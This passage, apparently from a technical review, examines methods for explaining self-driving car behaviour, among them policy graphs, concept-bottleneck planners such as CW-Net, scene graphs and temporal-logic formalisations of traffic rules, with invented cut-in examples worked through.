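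Liu and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of steps in which the graph gives the same action as the agent. Over about 2,000 steps per task, CAPS matched or beat two earlier methods on four of five small tasks. On the fifth, Cliffworld, Topin and Veloso's method did better because it could memorise a nearly deterministic policy.

In a test of CAPS, 163 online workers also saw a frame from Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They had to find the matching node in a graph and predict the car's next action. With CAPS, 32 of 46 (70 percent) got both right, compared with 7 of 45 for an older clustering method and 1 of 39 for a graph from Topin and Veloso's method. The abstract gives different figures, 80 percent for CAPS and 10 percent for the next-best method. The study is good evidence for labelling nodes, but it is weak evidence for learning them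 because only the CAPS graph had labels in words.

CAPS also highlights "critical states", the tenth of nodes with the lowest average action entropy. It highlights a tenth even if no decision matters much, and low entropy can miss important decisions, as in the red-light example. In the extended version, the program forces the agent to take a different action in a critical state and reports how long the task then takes and how likely it is to fail. This needs a simulator, and the network that estimates failure needs around 100,000 samples, so 500 steps are not enough for the whole method. After using this tool in Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students were more confident that they understood the agent and 8 were less confident. In a grid task, 15 of 51 were more confident and 10 were less. The abstract's figure of 68.2 percent matches neither result.

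### Which groupings preserve the policy?

Merging states is safe only if the differences between them don't matter, and what matters depends on the purpose. Li, Walsh and Littman set out the standard theory in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). They consider an agent that wants the largest total reward and ask whether it can solve a smaller, merged version of its problem instead. Their five criteria run from strict to loose:

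| Merge two states only if they share | Is the best policy for the merged problem always best in the original? |
|---|---|
| The rewards of every action and its probabilities of leading to each merged state | Yes |
| The expected total reward of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The expected total reward of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its expected total reward | Yes |
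| The best action | No |

The last criterion fails because it can merge states that share a best action but lead to different outcomes. Suppose a driver can turn left towards junction A or right towards junction B, and the best action at both is to go straight on. Going straight on leads to the destination from A but into a traffic jam from B. If the two junctions become one state, turning left and turning right look equally good, and the driver may turn right and end up in the jam.

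APG Gen comes closest to meeting the fourth criterion, because the states in each of its nodes share an action and have similar values. But those values are for the agent's own policy, which may not be optimal.

Someone explaining recorded behaviour doesn't need the best policy. The graph only has to reproduce what the agent does. For two scenes s₁ and s₂ in the same node, that requires

P(a|s₁) = P(a|s₂) for every action a

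P(c'|s₁,a) = P(c'|s₂,a) for every action a that the agent takes and every node c'

If the first condition holds throughout, the graph gives the right action probabilities for every individual scene, apart from sampling error. Intention values also depend on what happens later, so they require both conditions. Two cars in the same node may be equally likely to go straight now, but if one is about to reach a busy crosswalk and the other an empty road, the node's intention value is wrong for both.

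An analyst could check the first condition on nuScenes by testing whether a measurement that the discretiser discards, such as the exact distance to a pedestrian, still predicts braking among frames in the same node. D1b has about 15 frames per node, so the test would have to pool many nodes. Learned groupings need such checks at least as much. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that most approximate methods, especially those that learn the groups, lack the theory to show that the merged problem has an equivalent optimal policy.

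A graph that preserves behaviour can also lose the information needed to explain it. If drivers always brake for red lights and always brake for pedestrians, the first condition allows both situations in one node. The graph would then predict braking perfectly but would not show the reason for it. The second condition often separates the two situations, because a light and a pedestrian hold the car up for different lengths of time, but it does not guarantee this. Someone writing predicates by hand can keep a distinction that doesn't affect the next action if people will want to know about it.

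### Learning rules from given symbols

Inductive logic programming uses predicates that people have defined and learns only how to combine them. Given a list of these predicates and examples of when an action occurred, it searches for logical rules that cover many of those examples and few other cases.

The invented log of 400 steps from earlier shows how a simple version works. The learner first tests single conditions for braking. The car brakes in 64 percent of the steps with a pedestrian ahead, 42 percent of those with a crosswalk and 34 percent of those with another object. The learner keeps the pedestrian condition and adds the crosswalk, which raises the rate to 84 percent. Also requiring that no other objects are ahead raises it only to 85 percent and reduces the number of steps the rule covers from 32 to 20, so the learner stops at "brake if a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead".

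The learner then sets aside the 27 braking steps that this rule covers and looks for a rule for the other 73. The best remaining group is pedestrians without a crosswalk, at 38 percent. If the learner requires at least 50 percent, it stops there and leaves the 73 steps unexplained. Leaving them unexplained is more informative than forcing them into a rule, but it doesn't show whether the cause is missing vocabulary or variation between drivers.

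Rules pool data well because each one ignores every predicate it doesn't mention. But there are so many candidate rules that some will fit by chance. Montese's eleven predicates have 34 values in total, which allow 5,247 rules with up to three conditions. About a quarter of the frames count as braking, so a rule that covers three unrelated frames has a 1 in 64 chance of covering only braking frames. Among a thousand such rules, about 16 would do so by luck. Any rule the learner finds therefore needs to be confirmed on other scenes.

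Saulières's survey cites work that combines inductive logic programming with reinforcement learning to produce an automaton, a kind of flow chart, whose arrows are labeled with logical formulas for subgoals. However, only two of the survey's 34 imitation methods use rules to explain an agent after training, compared with twelve that build the agent from rules in the first place.

The vocabulary could come from a language or vision-language model, which might propose predicates that an engineer would overlook, such as a police officer directing traffic. But a program would then have to check every frame for such an officer. Suppose officers direct traffic in 0.1 percent of frames, and the detector flags 90 percent of those frames and 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 frames, it would correctly flag 90 and raise 999 false alarms, so about 8 percent of the frames in the new nodes would belong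 there. The parked car that GPT-4V invented, mentioned earlier, is this kind of false alarm. A proposed predicate would also have to pass the same test on new scenes as any other suspected missing descriptor.

### Building concepts into the planner

All these methods look at behaviour from outside. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the planner, using a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The work comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, the company behind nuScenes. One of its senior authors is Julie Shah, who, with Hayes, developed the question-answering algorithms for robots. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

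A neural planner first compresses the sensor data x into an internal summary h(x), then turns the summary into a path for the car. CW-Net goes between the two stages:

Original planner: path = g(h(x))

With CW-Net: c = k(h(x)), path = g'(c)

The list c contains a score for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the display shows the concepts to the driver. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and the paper's other senior author, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on these concepts. The team calls such explanations causally faithful because the displayed concepts are the ones that determine the path.

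People still choose the vocabulary. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The new stages also learn to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car drives as before. The difference in driving performance is small. Tomov puts it at less than 1 percent, although two nuPlan results in the 2024 version differ by 1.1 to 1.3 percent.

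The concepts, with an F1 score of 0.31 out of 1, are much less accurate than the driving. If false detections and missed cases were equally common, about seven in ten detections would be wrong. A car that used such inaccurate concepts only as yes-or-no facts probably couldn't drive almost as well as before. More likely, the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. A score of 0.62 for "close to cyclist" may lead to a different path from a score of 0.58 for reasons unrelated to cyclists. The explanation would then identify the right number inside the planner but label it misleadingly.

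### The cone and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tried CW-Net in three situations on a real car. In one, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there, and Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" one.

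A policy graph built from the first few runs would have supported the driver's mistake. The car stopped every time ObjectsNearby was Yes, so the rule would have fitted those runs perfectly, but it would have failed as soon as someone removed the cone. The concept display gave a better prediction because it described something the stop depended on. However, the display doesn't show whether the planner responded to a pattern that resembles a stopped vehicle, or whether the score with that name had come to mean something broader, such as "a place to stop". An engineer could test this by raising and lowering the score in scenes with and without real stopped vehicles.

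In the cyclist test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver inferred that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net showed that it was not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that an emergency system stopped the car when it got too close. After learning this, the driver rightly became more cautious around the cyclist.

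This test also limits Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, because the braking came from the backup system, which CW-Net does not explain. For one of the three car tests, Kenny and colleagues used a different variant, in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner and does not affect the path. Its concepts may still correlate with the planner's decisions, but the guarantee of causal faithfulness doesn't apply to them.

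Studies with people provide broader evidence. The 2024 version includes a study with 120 participants. MIT News reports that in later online studies, which used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The car tests cover only three situations and an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so they are better read as demonstrations than as an estimate of how often the display helps.

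### Predicting the car or reporting on the planner

An explanation can be good because it predicts what the car will do or because it reports what the planner computed. In the cyclist example, "the car stops for cyclists" correctly predicted the car's behavior in every run, even though the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. A passenger who heard only an accurate report of what the planner was doing would have expected a crash.

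A pedestrian deciding whether to step into the road needs to predict what the vehicle will do, and has no reason to care which module applies the brakes. A behavioural account also covers the whole vehicle, including backup systems and unintended interactions between modules. An auditor can produce one from a log, whereas CW-Net requires the manufacturer to insert new stages into the planner and retrain them, so an outsider depends on the company's cooperation. CW-Net also cannot be applied to the nuScenes recordings, because people were driving.

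A faithful report is most useful when conditions change. A pattern in past behaviour holds only as long as its cause does, as the cone example showed, and the rare situations that matter most have the fewest past cases. The safety driver needed to know that only the backup system was preventing a collision. Neither a long record of successful stops nor a surrogate agent that copied them perfectly would have revealed that. An engineer who has to repair the planner needs the same information.

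A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. A complete printout of the planner's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. CW-Net is more readable because it routes the planner's calculations through a short list of named concepts, but the names are reliable only if the classifier assigns them accurately. Because "close to cyclist" has an F1 score of 0.31, the label can give a driver a clue to what the planner is responding to, but the driver still has to check whether a cyclist is there.

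## What do descriptions with relations and time add?

Montese's predicates and CW-Net's concepts are flat lists of values. A list with PedestrianNearby = Yes and ObjectsNearby = Yes doesn't record whether the pedestrian is in front of the ego vehicle or in front of another car, or which of the two appeared first. Other researchers describe traffic with relations between objects, the order of events, or both. These descriptions can capture a cut-in like the one the flat predicates missed in scene 1084, but they need more computation, data or hand-written rules.

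### An invented cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving in the right-hand lane of a street with two lanes in its direction. A van is slightly ahead in the left lane, travelling at a steady 8 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing further along that lane. The van moves into the right lane to get round the pedestrian, and the ego vehicle brakes.

| Time | Van | Gap to van | Ego speed | Velocity | PedestrianNearby | ObjectsNearby |
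|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | In the left lane | 6.0 m | 10 m/s | High | No | Yes |
| 1 s | Touching the divider | 4.0 m | 10 m/s | High | No | Yes |
| 2 s | In the right lane | 3.5 m | 7 m/s | Medium | Yes | Yes |

The last three columns show Montese's predicates, with the repository's 18-metre limit. They are the same at 0 and 1 seconds, although the van has begun to cut in by 1 second. By 2 seconds the pedestrian is within range. Someone reading the last row would probably conclude that the car had braked for the pedestrian, who was never in its lane.

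### Scene graphs

The scene graphs used earlier to measure coverage would link the van to the ego vehicle with one labelled edge for each relation. *roadscene2vec* (2021), the tool behind the scenario search mentioned earlier, has five distance relations: Near_Collision (up to 4 feet, or 1.2 metres), Super_Near (7 feet, 2.1 metres), Very_Near (10 feet, 3.0 metres), Near (16 feet, 4.9 metres) and Visible (25 feet, 7.6 metres). If the objects are within the Near distance, it adds one of eight directions, such as Front_Left or Left_Front. It also links vehicles to nodes for the left, middle and right lanes.

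At 0 seconds, the van is Visible to the ego vehicle and in the left lane. At 1 second, it is Near and Front_Left. At 2 seconds, it is still Near, but its lane edge now leads to the middle lane, the ego vehicle's lane. This edge records the cut-in. The van's direction may still be Front_Left, because none of the eight directions means straight ahead and Front_Left applies even when the van is only a few centimetres left of centre.

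The graph does not show the reason for the cut-in. The pedestrian does not come within 25 feet of the van until about 0.4 seconds after the van touches the divider, so no edge connects the two when the van starts to swerve. Users can change the thresholds and choose which pairs of objects to compare. However, *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction* (2021), which feeds such graphs to a neural network, reports that many relation edges add noise and make training harder, while too few relation types limit what the model can express.

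The names of the relations mean little without the distances that define them. *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions* (2020) uses the same five distances in feet as *roadscene2vec*. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) uses the same five numbers in metres. The van's 3.5-metre gap is therefore a near collision there, but only Near in *roadscene2vec*. *CC-SGG* (2023) has only "safe" and "unsafe", based on the stopping distances in the British Highway Code. These sensibly grow with speed, but the code gives 12 metres at 20 miles per hour, so the van would be "unsafe" even before it left its own lane.

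*Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) defines its main relations by lane rather than by distance thresholds. Two vehicles have a longitudinal relation if one follows the other in the same lane, and a lateral relation if they are in adjacent lanes. The cut-in is then a single change from lateral to longitudinal. This is the shortest description of the manoeuvre, but it depends on the lane map, so a missing divider like the one in scene 1084 could hide the change.

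A scene graph only describes a scene, so its role depends on the program that uses it. In *GraphPilot* (2025), two language-based driving models, LMDrive and BEV-Driver, take the graph as input, which makes it part of the decision. One example graph records that a traffic light controls the ego vehicle's lane and that a bicycle is ahead in that lane. It also places the ego vehicle and an oncoming car each in front and to the left of the other, because each one's position is relative to the direction the other is facing. *GraphPilot* also tests shorter versions of the graph, including a road-level version that assigns objects to a road instead of a lane. In that version, the van's change of lane would appear only in its position relative to the ego vehicle.

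### The order of events and hidden objects

A scene graph of one moment contains no history. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) adds history with qualitative calculi, which are fixed sets of relations with rules for reasoning about them. One of these, the interval algebra, has thirteen relations between two intervals in time or space, such as before, meets, overlaps and during.

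Seen from above, the van and the right-hand lane each cover an interval across the road. As the van moves into the lane, the relation between the intervals changes from *before* to *meets*, *overlaps*, *starts* and finally *during*. A real van cannot skip from *before* to *during*, so a recording that shows this jump must be missing frames or contain an error. The same relations can also order events in time. If the ego vehicle started braking before the van started crossing, the cut-in cannot have been the first cause of the braking, although the driver may have seen it coming.

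Suchan and colleagues use these relations to keep track of objects that disappear from view. In the example, the van briefly hides the pedestrian as it crosses the divider. A detector that examines each picture separately would lose the pedestrian and then report a new one. Their program works in three steps:

1. A neural network detects the objects in the new picture, and a filter predicts where each known object should be.
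2. The program lists possible matches between detections and known objects. If an object has no match, the program needs an event to explain why, such as a missed detection or the object hiding behind another. Hiding is possible only if the predicted outlines overlap.
3. A solver chooses the combination with the best matches and the fewest costly events.

The method is a form of answer set programming. A programmer states the possible choices and the constraints, and a solver finds the combinations that satisfy them. In one recording, a car passes behind a bus at frame 235. The program infers that the bus is hiding the car and continues the same track when the car reappears at frame 268. In another recording, the program predicts when and where a hidden car will reappear, and a planner could use this prediction to slow down in time.

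On the KITTI driving dataset, the reasoning raised tracking accuracy from 45.7 to 50.5 percent for cars and from 28.7 to 32.6 percent for pedestrians. The tracker confused one car with another 165 times, down from 1,097, but false detections rose from 785 to 1,311. The gain was only 1.2 points on a dataset of crowds filmed from slightly above, where few people disappear completely.

The main drawback is computing time. On artificial data, processing a frame took 31 milliseconds with 10 objects, 62 with 20, 512 with 50 and about four seconds with 100. (Suchan and colleagues write that the program handles 20 objects at 30 frames per second, but 62 milliseconds per frame is about 16 frames per second.) The average nuScenes frame has 27 pedestrians and vehicles, so the computing time is manageable for an analyst working through a recording afterwards.

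The program explains observed movements, such as why a pedestrian vanished. It doesn't explain why the ego vehicle braked, although such an explanation could use the program's record that the van crossed the line first.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it to check behaviour against a norm. They combined German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions into formulas for motorways. This is their rule on safe distance, where e is the ego vehicle and o is any other vehicle:

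G( in_same_lane(e, o) ∧ in_front_of(e, o) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(o, e) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, e) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(e, o) )

G means "always", O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "in the previous step". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening in the previous step. The formula requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in within the last three seconds.

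Each predicate has an exact definition. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including one of the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's side. The safe distance is the gap that lets the ego vehicle stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can:

d_safe = v_e² / (2 |a_e|) − v_o² / (2 |a_o|) + v_e t_d

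Here v is speed, a is the hardest possible braking and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a_e to −10 and a_o to −10.5 metres per second squared, and t_d to 0.3 seconds.

When the van touches the divider, the safe distance is 5.00 − 3.05 + 3.00 = 4.95 metres, but the gap is only 4 metres. The ego vehicle still complies, because the cut-in has just begun. One second later, the ego vehicle has slowed, which reduces the safe distance to 1.50 metres, well below the gap of 3.5 metres.

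The result depends on numbers that the law doesn't contain. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit a computer, but one second is more realistic for a person. If the driver took one second to react and the ego vehicle stayed at 7 metres per second, the gap would still be 0.9 metres too short when the three seconds ran out, and the driver would break the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates codification, which writes the rule in logic, from concretisation, which fixes what its predicates mean.

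The exception is also so lenient that, if the ego vehicle had not braked, it would have hit the van two seconds after the cut-in began without first breaking this rule. A checker would therefore need a separate rule against collisions.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 62.9 percent kept a safe distance, 77.9 percent respected the speed limits and 36.6 percent obeyed every rule tested. The first figure is surprisingly low, since these parameters require a car at 30 metres per second to stay just 11 metres behind another at the same speed. All vehicles passed the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but only because the situations those rules govern never arose.

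Motorway rules are of limited use for the city driving in nuScenes. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Writing such formulas takes legal and technical work, which other researchers are trying to automate. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites TR2MTL, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) learn short formulas from simulated data to predict safety violations. These formulas have no legal authority, but in two driving case studies the monitors built from them were more accurate and easier to explain than existing ones.

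### Robustness: by how much is a rule met?

Robustness is a signed margin that measures by how much a condition holds (positive) or fails (negative). It distinguishes a gap one centimetre too short from one ten metres too short, which a yes-or-no result does not. For the safe distance, robustness is the gap minus d_safe. It is −0.95 metres when the van touches the divider and +2.00 metres a second later.

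*Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (Gressenbuch and Althoff, 2021) defines such margins for all the predicates in three of the motorway rules. When predicates are combined, "not" reverses the sign of the margin, "and" takes the smallest margin, "or" takes the largest, and "at least once in the last three seconds" takes the largest over that period.

Taking the smallest margin is a problem when the margins have different units. Suppose the van is 0.4 metres over the divider and points 0.1 radians towards the ego vehicle's lane. The cut-in margin is then 0.1, although this compares a distance with an angle. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore divide each quantity by a fixed range, 20 metres for lateral distances and π for angles. The values become 0.020 and 0.032, and the distance is now the smaller one, so the chosen ranges affect which part of the manoeuvre determines the margin.

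The margins help neural networks predict when other drivers will break a rule. This often worked better than first predicting the drivers' paths and then checking them against the rules.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, point out that these margins can ignore movement. A van 0.4 metres over the line has the same margin for "in the same lane" whether it is moving in or moving back out. They instead sample 1,000 possible paths for the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds and calculate how much of the time the predicate would keep its present value. They then rescale this share using the lowest and highest shares in the data, which are 0.19 and 0.99 for "in the same lane". The robustness is 0.88 if the two vehicles would share a lane 90 percent of the time, and 0.13 if they would share it 30 percent of the time. A statistical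 model approximates the result in about four milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving.

Lin and colleagues then added robustness to the score a planner uses to choose a path. In 100 motorway scenarios, 88 percent of the planned paths had greater robustness than the human driver's path, compared with 54 percent for a planner that used the older margins. Each planner was judged by the measure it was designed to maximise, so these percentages are not directly comparable. The average improvements were similar, at 52 and 48 percent.

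### Programs that decide and justify

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic program to make the driving decision itself. Neural networks turn the camera picture into facts, such as the car's lane, the colour of a traffic light and the predicted path of each object. Then 35 hand-written rules select an action. Each action has default conditions and exceptions. For example, moving left is an option if an obstacle other than a vehicle is ahead, but an exception rules this out if the left lane isn't clear.

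When an object suddenly enters the lane, the intended response is to change lanes if possible and otherwise brake. In the example, the pedestrian blocks the left lane, so the program would brake. It could then print the chain of rules and facts behind the decision: the van is ahead, in the same lane, and within stopping distance. Because the program used this chain to choose the action, the chain has the causal faithfulness that CW-Net's designers wanted. Its terms are also easier to check than a concept score.

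The justification is still only as reliable as the facts it uses. One published proof concludes that the left lane is clear because "there is no evidence" of an object in it. If the van hid the pedestrian from the camera, the program would have no evidence of the pedestrian either. Once the van had left the left lane, the program could decide to move into that lane and produce a logically valid justification. A record of hidden objects, like the one Suchan and colleagues maintain, would help.

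Speed is another limit. On hand-annotated KITTI frames, the average reasoning time ranged from 106 milliseconds on a campus to 413 in the city, with a maximum of 873. Kothawade and colleagues plan to take one picture per second and spend half of each second on perception and half on reasoning. If the van touched the divider just after one picture, the decision to brake could come almost two seconds later, when the ego vehicle would be about to hit it.

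They report that their system decided correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed, but they don't say how many cases there were. They left tests in the CARLA simulator and on a real car to future work. They also claim that the system will always be correct if its rules and inputs are correct, but this is true by definition, and the hard part of driving is getting both right.

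### Trees of actions, observations and rules

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) explains a vehicle's behaviour after the event, using a tree that connects the vehicle's action with what it observed and the relevant road rule. For the cut-in, an explanation could be "the car is slowing because a van is ahead in its lane and it must keep a safe distance". The same tree can be used to explain why the car did not do something else.

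This sentence would be a better explanation than "a pedestrian is nearby", but it would be the same if the van had always been in the right lane. Montese and colleagues criticise the method for leaving out the temporal context of decisions and the vehicle's objectives. An annotator could add "van cutting in" as an observation, but then the annotator, not the tree, would be supplying the order of events.

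The tree-based model that predicts the vehicle's action was right in 75 percent of test cases, and was more accurate for stopping and moving than for the other actions. In the other 25 percent, the path through the tree would lead to an action the vehicle did not take. The median uncertainty score was 0.95. The maximum of 1.46 for four actions suggests that the score is entropy in bits, in which case a typical prediction was almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

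Omeiza also carried out two studies with passengers in mind. In the first, Omeiza asked 101 people what they needed from explanations in various driving scenarios. In the second, Omeiza measured how safe 39 people felt in a driving simulator while varying how specific the explanations were and how accurately the vehicle perceived its surroundings. Varying both together is a good design because a specific explanation such as "van cutting in from the left" makes a perception error easier to notice than a vague one such as "obstacle ahead".

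### Can a policy graph use these descriptions?

Copying a whole scene graph into each discrete state would create far too many possible states for the log to cover. Even if the discretiser recorded only the distance relation (five values or none) and the lane (left, middle or right) of the three nearest road users, there would be 18³ = 5,832 combinations. This would raise D1b's possible states to more than 700 million, over 20,000 for every frame in the log.

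A better approach is to compute the relations outside the graph and add only the result, as a yes-or-no predicate. For example, CutIn could be Yes if a vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane began entering that lane within the last three seconds. This doubles the number of possible states, but it splits only the states in which a cut-in occurred. Like IdleTime, CutIn also gives the graph a short memory. The program can give the cut-in as a purpose only if there is a matching desire, such as braking for a vehicle that cuts in.

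The formula for such a predicate should refer only to the past. The part of the safe-distance rule inside the outer "always" meets this condition. But the motorway rule on making room for vehicles joining from a ramp applies only if the other vehicle later enters the main road, so a predicate based on it would use information from the future, as NextIntersection does.

Rare events remain a problem. If one nuScenes scene in thirty contained a cut-in, the log would have about 28 cut-ins. That is enough to estimate how often drivers brake for one, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the true rate is 80 percent, but far too few to estimate separate rates for different speeds, lane positions and intersections.

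Robustness could add information without adding states if each node stored the average and smallest safe-distance margins among its frames. An auditor could then see that drivers in one state had four metres to spare on average, while those in another were one metre short, even if both states have ObjectsNearby = Yes. With D1b's average of 15 frames per state and a standard deviation of three metres in the margins, the standard error of the average would be about 0.8 metres, or more if the frames come from the same few scenes. The program would still combine actions from safe and unsafe gaps within a node, so the margins would help people judge the behaviour more than predict it.

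The relational record could also stay outside the policy graph. The program would take the intention from the graph and add details from the scene, such as "a van had entered the lane one second earlier". This needs no extra states, but the added detail only describes the scene. Before writing "because a van had entered", an analyst would have to test the cut-in like any other suspected missing descriptor, which means making it a predicate, at least in a small graph built for the test.
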